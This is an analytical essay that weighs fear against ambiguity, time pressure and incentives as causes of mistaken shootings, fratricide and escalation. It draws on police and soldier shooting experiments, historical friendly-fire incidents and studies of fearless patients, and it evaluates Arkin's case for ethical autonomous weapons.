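# Which human failures under threat come from fear, and which from uncertainty and incentives

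## Fear, uncertainty and incentives as rival explanations of failure

Soldiers and police officers under threat sometimes shoot people who pose no danger, attack their own side, or turn a standoff into a fight. The usual explanation is that danger frightens people, and frightened people see, judge and aim badly. But people in danger also tend to have poor evidence, very little time, and orders or training that punish some mistakes more heavily than others. Those conditions might produce the same failures in someone who felt no fear. The distinction matters in practice because one argument for letting machines make decisions about force is that they do not panic.

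Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes that argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), which gives six reasons why armed robots might one day behave better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. Designers can leave out emotions that cloud judgement, such as fear and anger. A robot can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new information to an expected story and neglecting whatever contradicts it, which Arkin counts among the probable causes of the USS Vincennes's attack on an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also have better sensors, combine information from many sources faster, and record and report violations by the soldiers on their team.

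Arkin went further in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), arguing that a robot could take on risk to protect civilians, which soldiers learn to do but some find hard in practice. He expected such machines "not soon and not easily", and only for narrow tasks alongside human troops. In a paper for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), he gave the same reasons and estimated that this kind of ethical software was a decade or two away from battlefield use.

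Arkin's case combines an empirical claim, that fear and other emotions cause soldiers' failures, with an engineering claim, that machines will lack those emotions. A robot without emotions could still fire on the wrong people if such shootings come from bad evidence or bad incentives. The engineering claim is also less secure than it was in 2010, since language models are trained on human writing and may acquire something like emotion from it. Critics also reply that soldiers' emotions prevent some atrocities as well as cause others.

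Fear plays a rather small part in Arkin's own evidence. In the 2006 US Army survey he cites, about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly. Those with high levels of anger, heavy combat exposure or a positive screening for mental health problems were nearly twice as likely to report it. This is evidence about anger and combat, and about cruelty more than mistaken shots. On fear itself, he quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer but offers no measurement. His list of explanations for war crimes includes revenge and frustration, but also unclear orders, the lack of a clearly defined enemy, and pressure for a high body count, all three of which a robot could face.

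Even the point about self-preservation concerns incentives rather than fear. A soldier who holds fire against a real attacker may die, so a calm soldier who wants to live still has a reason to shoot early. Arkin's robot can wait because its commander can accept losing it. Its advantage comes from the reward structure, meaning the gains and penalties that training, orders or institutions attach to each outcome. If the commander ordered it to protect nearby troops above all else, it would shoot early too.

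### The failures and the other possible causes

Panic fire is shooting without an identified target, started or kept going by alarm. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Escalation is a step by one side that raises the level of force or threat in a conflict. It counts as a failure here when neither side wanted the fight that follows.

Ambiguity, like fear, could produce any of these failures. A hand coming out of a pocket may hold a gun or a phone, and for a moment the evidence fits both.

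Time pressure limits how long people can wait for better evidence. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of gaze training for police cadets, cites an experiment in which suspects who began with a gun pointing at the ground took 360 milliseconds on average to raise it, aim and fire. Officers who already had their weapons trained on the suspect took 380 milliseconds to respond. An officer who waits for the gun to move will therefore fire second on average, and staying calm would do little to change that.

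Rewards can bias decisions even when nobody is in danger. In the computer task used in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, players shot unarmed figures more often than they failed to shoot armed ones. They faced only a screen, yet made the kind of error that people tend to blame on fear. The pattern is consistent with how the game awards points, though an experiment that changed the points and found that behaviour changed too would be stronger evidence.

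All of these influences can affect an emotionless agent, meaning a decision-maker whose choices depend only on its evidence, available time and payoffs.

### Two ways to make the same mistake

Psychologists use signal detection theory to describe decisions such as whether to fire on an unidentified contact. The contact is either hostile or harmless, and the decision-maker either fires or holds fire.

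| | Fires | Holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Contact is hostile** | Hit | Miss |
| **Contact is harmless** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A "hit" here is a correct decision to fire, whether or not the bullet hits the target. Nine of the fifteen studies in the review *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* gave officers shoot/no-shoot tasks with these four outcomes.

The outcomes in the table depend on two separate quantities. Sensitivity is how well the decision-maker tells hostile from harmless contacts. The decision threshold is how strong the evidence of hostility must be before the decision-maker acts. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer can adjust the threshold to the payoffs of hits and false alarms, and that an exact formula gives the best threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms.

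Three invented officers show why the distinction matters. Officer A shoots 84 per cent of armed suspects and 16 per cent of unarmed ones. Officer B shoots 93 and 31 per cent, and Officer C 69 and 31 per cent. B and C shoot unarmed people equally often, but for different reasons. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. It is about 2 for A and B and about 1 for C. B can tell a gun from a telephone as well as A can, but fires on weaker evidence. C demands about as much evidence as A but is worse at telling the two objects apart. Better lighting might help C, while B needs different training or incentives.

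A single error rate is therefore little help in explaining why people fail. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that when people watching for rare targets over long periods detect fewer of them, their sensitivity may have declined or their threshold may have risen, and the number of detections alone cannot separate the two. A high hit rate can mislead in the same way. In a close-combat assessment described in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, the hit rate was perfect because all 24 participants shot an armed, aggressive role player, but six also shot an unarmed role player who behaved aggressively, and two shot an unarmed, passive one.

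The base rate, the share of all contacts that are hostile, matters as well. If one contact in a hundred is hostile, Officer A will meet ten hostile and 990 harmless people in a thousand encounters, and will fire correctly about eight times and wrongly about 158 times. The mistakes outnumber the correct shots because harmless people are so common that even a modest false-alarm rate produces many errors, not because fear has impaired A's judgment.

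### What fear could change

Fear is the bodily and mental state that a perceived danger produces, including its effects on attention, judgement and movement. It could lower sensitivity, so that a frightened person sees less clearly. It could lower the threshold for firing, so that the person sees as well as before but fires on weaker evidence. Or it could leave the decision sound but spoil its execution, for example by making the person's hands shake or causing them to jerk the trigger.

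The evidence that fear dulls perception is weaker than one might expect. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, de Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues (2022) had 52 people look for a faint striped pattern while the colour of a dot signalled whether an electric shock might come. Under threat, their heart rates slowed, a sign of the freezing response, and their sensitivity to the pattern rose slightly, from 1.55 to 1.66. Their threshold for reporting a pattern did not reliably change under threat, but it did change with how often the pattern appeared. People who had just seen it in 80 per cent of trials were readier to report one than people who had seen it in 20 per cent. An agent without emotions would also show this base-rate effect. The participants had no weapon and no need to hurry, so we can infer little about a gunfight from the result.

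*The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues* also used the threat of shock while people judged whether an act was aggressive. It found no change in their sensitivity or in their threshold for calling an act aggressive. Seeing an onlooker's frightened face did lower the threshold, but an onlooker's fear is information about the scene that even a calm observer would have reason to use.

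*The Impact of Acute Stress Physiology on Skilled Motor Performance* reviews a series of experiments in which police officers reacted faster, aimed worse and shot more unarmed targets when facing someone or something that could shoot back. Shooting an unarmed target is an error of decision, whereas poor aim is an error of execution. A fearless machine with a steady mount might aim well and still shoot unarmed targets.

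The harm from pressure seems plainest in execution. Ibrahim, Wittig and Herzberg (2026), in *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision*, cite New York police hit rates of 30 per cent when nobody returned fire and 18 per cent when officers were under attack. Fear is only one difference between those situations, since officers under attack may also be moving, hurrying or firing from behind cover. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which perceived pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8 per cent and raised decision errors only slightly. But in another study they describe, police recruits on their first stressful exercise were markedly more anxious than in a calmer one and shot about as accurately.

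### The counterfactual test

The way to separate fear from the other causes is to ask whether a failure would still occur without fear if the evidence, time and payoffs stayed the same. Epidemiologists ask the same kind of question about diseases. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) traces the idea to David Hume and sorts people into four types by what would happen to them with and without an exposure. Encounters under threat can be sorted the same way. In some, the person would shoot wrongly with or without fear. In others, they would do so only with fear, or only without it, because fear would have made them hold back. In the rest, they would not shoot wrongly either way.

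Nobody can observe the same encounter both with and without fear, so an investigator can rarely be certain whether fear caused a particular failure. Experiments get around this by comparing averages, but opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If fear causes ten wrong shots in one set of encounters and prevents ten in another, the comparison will show no effect.

Panic fire involves alarm by definition, so it can't occur without fear. The useful question is whether people who weren't afraid would still shoot at unidentified targets. Another difficulty is that whatever frightens people usually changes the stakes too. An opponent who can shoot back makes an officer anxious and makes a miss more dangerous, so extra shots at unarmed people could come from the anxiety or the higher stakes. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving shocks regardless of how participants answer, but that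 is less like combat.

Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, came close to testing fear against uncertainty directly. They had 79 soldiers decide whether to shoot virtual figures in friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or an ambiguous blend of the two. Mistakes brought an electric shock from a belt in one session and a harmless vibration in the other. With clear patterns, the false-alarm rate was 12 per cent under threat of shock and 11 per cent without it. With blended patterns, it was 27 per cent under threat and 29 per cent without it. Ambiguity lowered both the soldiers' sensitivity (their ability to tell enemy from friend) and their threshold for shooting, while the threat of shock did not reliably change either.

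The experiment can't rule out an effect of fear, because the shock barely frightened anyone. Anxiety scores afterwards averaged 33 on a scale from 20 to 80, against 32 after the vibration, and both count as low. Cantelon and colleagues also acknowledge earlier experiments in which the threat of shock did increase false alarms. Their own results do show that ambiguity can more than double wrong shots among soldiers who are hardly anxious.

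Other kinds of evidence fill some of the gaps. A few people have little capacity for fear, and their mistakes show which failures can occur without it, though whatever dulled their fear may have changed other things as well. Researchers can also use idealised models to calculate what an emotionless agent should do given the evidence, deadline and payoffs. If the best policy still includes some mistaken shots, fear is not necessary for them, although the calculation cannot show why a particular soldier fired. Machines that do the same job as people offer a more direct comparison, but they usually differ from people in sensors, speed and training as well as in lacking fear.

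### Why the shares need not add up

A single failure can also require several causes. Alongside the counterfactual model, Suzuki describes a "sufficient cause" model, in which an outcome follows once a whole set of conditions is in place, and removing any one of them disables that set. A mistaken shooting might require dim light, half a second to decide and a frightened officer. Better light, more time or less fear would each have prevented it. Suzuki concludes that in most population health settings it is not meaningful to look for "the" cause, and much the same holds for many failures under threat. Whether fear or uncertainty is responsible is then often a question of what share of failures would disappear without the fear, and what share without the uncertainty.

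Those shares can add up to more than 100 per cent when causes act together. Suppose that of 100 wrong shots, 40 needed only ambiguity and 60 needed both ambiguity and fear. Removing fear would prevent 60 and removing ambiguity would prevent all 100, so the shares add up to 160 per cent. One cause's share therefore doesn't show how much is left for other causes to explain. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar error in medicine, where writers have taken a figure of about 25 per cent for the major breast cancer risk factors to imply that the other 75 per cent of the disease is not understood.

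The same paper draws on a distinction by the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins between cases that would not have happened without a factor and cases to which the factor contributed. A frightened officer may fire out of alarm at a figure that a calm officer, or an agent without emotions, would also have shot given the same view and the same half second to decide. Fear contributed to that shot but was not necessary for it.

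## What fear does to the decision to fire

Researchers measure how much fear affects the decision to shoot by frightening people on purpose and counting the extra mistakes. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012, *Why police officers are more inclined to shoot when they're anxious*) gave 36 Dutch police officers a shooting test twice, once with a cannon ready to fire plastic bullets at them and once with the cannon switched off.

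### The plastic-bullet experiment

The officers stood five metres from a life-size video screen, each holding a pistol that fired blanks and marked its aim with a laser. Suspects appeared suddenly from behind objects, and the officer had to shoot those who drew a gun and fired, but hold fire if they showed empty hands and surrendered. Tactical Science's *The Anxiety Bias*, a newsletter summary of the study, describes the cannon as an air-powered device that was pointed at the officers' legs and hit each officer five to seven times. Each officer met 48 suspects with the cannon on and 48 with it off. With it on, officers reported more anxiety and mental effort, and their hearts beat faster.

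| | Cannon off | Cannon on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering suspects shot | 11.8% | 18.3% |
| Average time to shoot an armed suspect | 493 ms | 467 ms |
| Shots on target | 83.7% | 78.1% |

Shots at unarmed suspects rose by about 55 per cent, well below the near doubling that *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reports from the same figures. If half the suspects were unarmed, each officer shot about three unarmed suspects with the cannon off and between four and five with it on.

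Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxiety had made the officers more ready to fire, which amounts to a lower decision threshold. The officers shot armed suspects faster when anxious. Poorer perception would also have produced more false alarms, but it should have made those shots slower. Eye trackers worn by 20 of the officers recorded hardly any change in where they looked or for how long. The wrong shots came 80 to 100 milliseconds sooner than the correct ones, probably too soon for the officer to have checked the suspect's hands. Many officers said afterwards that, with the cannon on, they often shot as soon as they saw a suspect.

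Officers also fired these snap shots with the cannon off, so anxiety seems to have strengthened an existing habit. It also made the officers faster in general. The average response time fell by 26 milliseconds with the cannon on, and the extra snap shots would account for only about 7 of those. This estimate assumes that every wrong shot was a snap shot and that officers fired just as many snap shots at armed suspects. In that case, the cannon added six or seven snap shots per hundred suspects, each about 100 milliseconds quicker than usual.

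An officer who fires sooner has collected less evidence. In a timed test, a lower threshold for firing can therefore make people look worse at telling suspects apart even when they see as well as before.

### Fear or the cost of hesitating

Switching on the cannon changed both the officers' fear and their incentives, so we can't tell from the result which of the two moved their threshold for firing. The cannon fired only when the suspect had a gun, so hesitating in front of an armed man could now hurt, while shooting a man who was surrendering had the same consequences as before. Officers who wanted to avoid pain therefore had reason to fire on weaker evidence, whether or not they were afraid. This holds even if a quick shot could not stop the bullet, as long as the officers thought it might.

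Other experiments tie the pain to different events. Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, had 54 police recruits and 22 civilians play a shooting game in a brain scanner. One of two opponents drew either a gun or a phone. With one opponent, participants received an electric shock for any error, whether they shot too early, too late or at a phone. With the other, errors brought no shock. Under threat of shock, the recruits shot armed opponents faster and more reliably but also shot more opponents who were holding phones. The civilians showed no such rise in wrong shots, though a modest rise could easily go undetected in a group of 22.

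Although the rules of this game punished all errors equally, in practice slowness was punished most, because an algorithm kept adjusting the deadline so that players would lose about half of their encounters with armed opponents. Players who wanted fewer shocks therefore had good reason to hurry. Recruits with more activity in a midbrain region linked to freezing were faster on their correct shots but no more likely to shoot wrongly, so the brain scans also provide little evidence that the most frightened people made the most mistakes.

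The soldiers studied by Cantelon and colleagues, whose threshold did not reliably change, also got a shock for either kind of error, but faced no deadline that tightened as they improved. But the shocks barely frightened them. Police experiments have frightened people more. All six studies of high-threat scenarios in the review *Factors Influencing Marksmanship in Police Officers* found a significant rise in anxiety.

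Experiments can separate fear from payoffs more cleanly by giving shocks that don't depend on what people do. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, asked 22 volunteers to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones, while a shock might arrive at any time. The volunteers made fewer wrong presses under threat. *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition* reports the same improvement in 61 people, who also responded more slowly. Aylward, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of induced anxiety on affective response inhibition*, ran a version at two public events, using emotional stimuli such as fearful faces. Threat slowed responses again but did not make people better at holding back.

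| Experiment | What brought the pain | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Nieuwenhuys and colleagues | Meeting an armed suspect | Faster shots, more wrong ones |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Any error, but mostly slowness | Faster shots, more wrong ones among recruits |
| Cantelon and colleagues | Misses and false alarms alike | No reliable change in threshold |
| Robinson and colleagues | Nothing the volunteer did | Fewer wrong responses |

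People became more prone to fire in the two experiments that gave them a reason to hurry. This is consistent with the view that payoffs caused much of the effect, but doesn't prove it, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Pressing a key in response to a symbol is very different from facing a gunman, and dread of a shock that may come at any moment may affect people differently from fear of the person in front of them. Cantelon and colleagues suggest that predictable and unpredictable shocks push behaviour in opposite directions. A better test would use the Dutch video task and vary fear and payoffs separately. Some officers would face a cannon that fired at random, and others would lose money for each slow shot but face no cannon.

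The same Dutch group found that threat also changed how readily officers shot at an approaching attacker. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or one that gave electric shocks. Officers fired earlier at the man with the electric knife. They underestimated his distance in both cases, but no more with the electric knife, so they treated the same perceived distance as more dangerous.

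A calm person would also keep an electric knife farther away than a plastic one. But officers who only had to say when they would shoot did not say it any earlier for the electric knife. If they had just judged that it deserved more room, their spoken answers should have shifted too. The difference between shooting and speaking suggests that anxiety affects the movement as it unfolds more than it affects considered judgment. Payoffs could also explain the difference, because saying "shoot" does not stop a man with a knife, so saying it early brings no benefit.

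Arrests show a clearer division between choosing an action and carrying it out. Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions*, had officers bring an uncooperative suspect under control at two levels of threat. The officers' choice of action depended only on the level of threat. Officers who felt more anxious communicated worse, used less proportionate force and carried out their techniques less well. Even an officer without emotions would respond more strongly to a more dangerous suspect, whereas clumsiness and poor communication look more like effects of fear. The link with anxiety is only a correlation, though, and an arrest that is going badly will make most people anxious. The division between choice and execution is also imperfect, because how much force to use is partly a decision.

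### Narrowed attention

The review *Anxiety and performance* describes three levels at which anxiety can interfere with a skilled action: what people attend to, how they interpret it, and what their bodies do.

The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed in 1959 that people take in fewer cues as they become more aroused. This helps at first, because they lose the irrelevant cues before the ones they need. With more arousal, they start to miss needed cues too. A frightened officer might stare at a suspect's face or weapon and miss a colleague stepping into the line of fire. A later account, attentional control theory, holds that anxiety weakens people's deliberate control of attention, so whatever is most striking or threatening distracts them more easily.

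Experiments with electric shocks suggest that threat shifts attention instead of simply shrinking it. According to the review *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, the threat of shock speeds up early perception and makes people better at noticing negative information, but harms short-term memory and performance on tasks with emotional distractions.

The evidence on whether threat changes where police officers look is mixed. The plastic-bullet experiment found almost no change in gaze, but its suspects appeared so suddenly that the officers had little to search. An earlier study by the same group, which Tactical Science mentions, found that officers under threat looked more at an opponent's head and weapon.

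Training and experience seem to matter at least as much as fear. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* describes a comparison of elite officers and rookies in which the elite officers fixed their eyes on the object in the suspect's hand at the decisive moment, while the rookies glanced at their own gun in 84 per cent of trials. When the object was a phone, the rookies wrongly decided to shoot 62 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the elite officers. In another experiment in the same review, people who had practised telling guns from harmless objects for 20 minutes averaged 0.48 errors in a later test, compared with 1.34 for a group that had practised identifying letters. The groups did not differ significantly in decision speed. The practice taught people to look straight at the object and was not designed to reduce their fear.

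A racing heart does not determine how well someone scans a scene. The review also describes 44 officers who faced an armed attacker in a live exercise, where heart rates rose from about 86 to 181 beats per minute. Some officers scanned the scene efficiently, with a few long eye movements, and 86 per cent of them returned fire. Only half of the inefficient scanners did, although their heart rates rose by a similar amount. More of the efficient scanners had tactical training.

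### Expecting a threat

Nieuwenhuys and colleagues favour an explanation based on interpretation, in which anxious officers expect a threat and need less evidence to confirm it. The snap shots fit this well, but they also fit the payoff explanation. An officer might shoot early because he thinks the suspect probably has a gun, or because he thinks it is too dangerous to wait and see. The design did not make suspects more likely to carry guns when the cannon was on, so officers would have been wrong to expect guns more strongly. Being more ready to shoot, however, could have been a sensible response to the risk of pain.

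Expectations can cause mistaken shots without any increase in fear. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, 306 officers received information from a dispatcher and then, in a firearms simulator, met a person who might or might not have been armed. Wrong information from the dispatcher led to significantly more shooting errors. An emotionless agent that trusted the dispatcher would make the same errors, and giving the message some weight would be reasonable if dispatchers are usually right.

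Anger can have a similar effect. *Emotion Guided Threat Detection* (Baumann and DeSteno, 2010) reports five experiments in which people had to judge quickly whether someone was holding a gun. Baumann said in an interview with Northeastern University's *3Qs* that participants wrote essays to bring on an emotion such as happiness, sadness, disgust or anger. The angry participants more often mistook everyday objects, such as wallets, for guns. They were in no danger and no payoff had changed, so this is better evidence than the plastic-bullet experiment that emotion itself has an effect, although the emotion here was anger rather than fear.

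Wormwood, Lynn and colleagues (2016) came closer to testing fear itself and found a different pattern. They had people play a shooting game after the Boston Marathon bombing. When the experimenters framed the attack negatively, participants became worse at telling guns from other objects but no readier to shoot. The effect was larger in people whom the bombing had affected more. Fear may therefore make people worse at identifying guns in some circumstances and readier to shoot in others, or the Dutch officers may have been readier to shoot because the cannon changed the payoffs.

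### Faster and poorer movement

The effects of fear on the body are the easiest to see. *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010) was a pilot study in which seven officers shot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with coloured soap cartridges. When the opponent fired back, the officers moved faster, made themselves smaller and shot less accurately. They also blinked about three times as often, although their eyes were closed for less than 3 per cent of the time. Renden, Landman and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of anxiety on the execution of police arrest and self-defense skills*, found similar effects in 13 officers who had to kick, block or restrain an attacker. When the attacker had a knife that delivered shocks instead of a rubber one, the officers reacted faster, leaned back while kicking, ducked while blocking, and performed worse.

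Some of this behavior is a sensible way to avoid pain. A fearless robot designed to protect itself might also duck, and would aim worse while ducking. Shaking hands and closed eyes are harder to explain without fear, since they don't make the opponent less likely to hit you.

*Sitting duck or scaredy-cat* (Nieuwenhuys, Weber and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off between protection and accuracy. Officers preferred to step aside before firing. Those who did felt less anxious, took longer to aim and shot more accurately than those who fired before stepping, but they were also more likely to get hit. The researchers suspect that having to suppress their preferred response made officers more anxious.

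Haste can also make it harder to tell whether to shoot. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* points out that an officer who prepares to fire by raising a pistol to eye level too early may block their own view of the suspect's hands.

Hope (2016) cites work from 1998 in which officers hit the target more than 90 per cent of the time in static tests, but only 15 to 50 per cent of the time in real incidents. This gap does not measure the effect of fear alone on aim, because real targets move, often in poor light, which would make a calm shooter less accurate too.

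In training studies, practice seems to protect officers' aim better than their decisions. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, had 27 officers practise either with or without an opponent who shot back. Before training, both groups shot less accurately under threat. Afterwards, those who had practised under threat no longer lost accuracy, and the benefit was still there four months later. The same research group then tried to train the decision to fire. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* reports that 57 officers shot 9.7 per cent of surrendering suspects under low threat and 16.5 per cent under high threat, and that three weeks of practice did not remove the difference. A meta-analysis, *Negative Consequences of Pressure on Marksmanship May be Offset by Early Training* (2022), found that accuracy under pressure improved by 1.1 per cent with each year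 of service, but experience had no effect on decisions or reaction times.

Practice may help officers manage their fear, which steadies their aim, but leave them with the same reason to shoot early, because they can still get hurt if they hesitate. Three weeks may also have been too short to change a habit.

### Firing with no enemy present

In war, one mistaken shot can set off hundreds more. On the night of 24–25 February 1942, anti-aircraft gunners around Los Angeles fired more than 1,400 shells when no air raid was taking place. The United States had been at war for eleven weeks. A Japanese submarine had shelled an oil installation near Santa Barbara the evening before, and naval intelligence had warned of an attack within ten hours. According to the official history of the Army Air Forces, radar then picked up an unidentified object about 120 miles out to sea. Shortly after three in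 the morning, observers saw a balloon carrying a red flare over Santa Monica, and four batteries opened fire.

After that, much of the apparent evidence of aircraft came from the gunners' own fire. Searchlights lit the smoke from bursting shells, and people on the ground mistook it for planes. Witnesses reported anything from one plane to several hundred. The acting commander of the anti-aircraft brigade first thought he saw fifteen planes and later decided they were smoke. Japan said after the war that it had sent no aircraft over the city.

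Navy Secretary Frank Knox blamed "jittery nerves". Fear may well explain why the firing went on so long, but a calm gunner who had the same warning and then saw a light in the sky would also have had some reason to shoot. The fighter pilots' commanders had the same warnings but kept their planes on the ground, because they had few planes and wanted to know the size and direction of the attack first. They may have been calmer than the gunners, but they also had more to lose by acting early, whereas a gunner risked little more than wasted shells.

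At Kiska, an island in the Aleutians off Alaska, the mistake was deadlier. The Japanese garrison of more than 5,000 had slipped away in fog more than two weeks before about 34,000 American and Canadian troops began landing on 15 August 1943 to retake the island. The troops moved inland through more fog, and patrols that ran into each other opened fire. Depending on the account, about twenty to thirty men were killed ashore, most shot by their own side and the others killed by mines and booby traps.

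These soldiers were surely frightened, but they also had very bad information about how likely they were to meet the enemy. In May the Japanese garrison on nearby Attu had fought almost to the last man and killed about 550 Americans, and the commanders told their troops to expect the same at Kiska. A soldier who believed that thousands of enemies were on the island, and who saw a shape where he expected none of his own side, could reasonably conclude that it was probably Japanese. In fact, none of the contacts were hostile. An emotionless agent with the same briefing could also have fired, and sending a scouting party ashore beforehand might have prevented more deaths than greater courage would have.

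### How one shot leads to others

Police and soldiers call it contagious fire when one person's shot prompts others to shoot. Fear can play a part, since a sudden bang can startle someone into pulling a trigger. But soldiers usually have a reason to fire, so a shot nearby also makes it more likely that an enemy is there.

Suppose that one contact in a hundred is hostile, and that every soldier shoots like Officer A, who fires at 84 per cent of hostile contacts and 16 per cent of harmless ones. A soldier is then 5.25 times as likely to fire at a hostile contact as at a harmless one (84 divided by 16). Another soldier who hears one shot but can't see the contact should raise the chance that it is hostile from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. If three soldiers had each seen the contact separately and then fired, the chance would be about 59 per cent.

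But the second and third soldiers may have fired only because they heard the first. In that case the three shots carry no more information than one, and the chance is still about 5 per cent. A listener who counts them as three sightings will be far too confident and may fire as well, which misleads the next person even more. Economists call this an informational cascade, after a 1992 model by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in which rational people copy one another and end up making the same mistake. A careful agent would discount the later shots, but it would need to know who had seen something and who had only heard shots. In fog or darkness there may be no way to find out.

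Return fire makes matters worse. Once one patrol at Kiska had shot at another, the second patrol really was under attack, and its only mistake was about who was shooting.

Something similar may have happened in New York in 1999, when four police officers fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man standing in the doorway of his building. The officers said they mistook his wallet for a gun, and that when one of them fell backwards off the steps, the others thought Diallo had shot him. Each officer was probably afraid, but they also had what looked like fresh evidence of a gunfight, most of which they had produced themselves.

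Fear and information could both be at work here, and the remedies differ. If alarm is spreading, calmer people should help. If people are treating one another's shots as stronger evidence of a threat than they are, it would help more to have them call out what they have seen themselves, or to have one person with a clear view control the firing.

### Anger and the mistreatment of civilians

Soldiers in combat also harm people they have not mistaken for enemies. Arkin's figures on mistreatment come from a 2006 survey by the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Reported mistreatment was nearly twice as common among troops with high anger or heavy combat exposure. This fits the laboratory finding that angry people see more guns, although someone who kicks a civilian has usually not misjudged a threat.

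Combat exposure is also hard to interpret. Troops who had lost a member of their team reported more violations, which could reflect grief or a wish for revenge. But troops who see a lot of combat also spend more time among civilians in dangerous places, search more houses and have more chances to mistreat someone. More than a quarter of the soldiers and about a third of the marines did not agree that their sergeants and officers had made it clear not to mistreat noncombatants. Leadership of this kind shapes orders and incentives, and could affect the behaviour of someone who felt neither anger nor fear.

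Because the survey measured everything at one time, it cannot show whether anger led to mistreatment, whether mistreating people made soldiers angrier, or whether heavy combat caused both. It also relied on what people were willing to admit, and angry respondents may have been readier to admit what they had done. Fear hardly appears in the results. The closest measure was a mental health screening that combined anxiety with depression and acute stress, and it covered how soldiers had felt in recent weeks rather than when they struck someone.

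## Errors that fear prevents

Fear also keeps people out of trouble. Someone who never felt it might walk up to an armed stranger, or keep playing a game that was ruining them. Disease and injury have left a few people with almost no fear. Their mistakes suggest which errors fear prevents in other people, although their brain damage usually affects more than fear.

### A woman who approaches danger

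The best known of these people is an American woman whom researchers call S.M. A rare genetic disorder, Urbach–Wiethe disease, destroyed her amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain that helps trigger fear. Her intelligence, memory and perception are normal. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her with live snakes and spiders, a haunted house and horror films.

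S.M. had said for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. At an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for more than three minutes. She asked 15 times to touch the larger snakes, although an employee kept warning her that they could bite, and she reached for a tarantula before someone stopped her. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. When researchers asked why she wanted to touch animals she knew were dangerous, she said she was curious. In a haunted house, she walked ahead of a group of strangers, laughed at the people dressed as monsters and poked one of them in the head.

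Outside the laboratory, people have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty in noticing threats and learning to avoid them probably contributed. In signal detection terms, her errors are misses. But she lives in a poor, high-crime area, and the study did not compare her with neighbours who feel fear normally.

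The pet shop is better evidence, because S.M. knew about the danger there. She also said that most people would find the horror films frightening. So she could recognise a danger and still not act on it. An emotionless agent given a heavy penalty for a snake bite would have kept its distance. In most people, fear seems to supply that penalty. A machine's designers could supply it instead, but they would have to think of it in advance.

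S.M. is not completely fearless. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) describes a test in which she and two other patients with similar damage breathed in carbon dioxide. They gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they called the feeling panic and said it was new to them. The amygdala therefore seems to matter for fear of snakes and gunmen, but not for fear that starts inside the body. S.M. may also be unusual, since the review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* cites another patient with amygdala damage who expressed a normal range of emotion.

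### When caution pays and when it costs

*Emotion-based learning* describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They have normal intelligence, but because of the damage they keep entering bad relationships and business deals, and often lose their careers and savings. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, to reproduce this problem in the laboratory.

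Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing what each deck contains. Every card brings a gain, but some also bring a loss. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the following payoffs.

| | Gain per card | Losses over ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decks A and B | $100 | $1,250 | $250 down |
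| Decks C and D | $50 | $250 | $250 up |

Healthy players usually learn to prefer decks C and D, but patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing A and B, where eighty cards are enough to lose the whole $2,000.

Antonio Damasio, one of the researchers, explained this with the "somatic marker hypothesis", the idea that bodily reactions to past losses steer people away from bad choices. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, healthy players sweat slightly before they choose a card. The patients do not, and they seem to base their choices mostly on very recent results. On this account, feeling a little dread before choosing would have saved them money.

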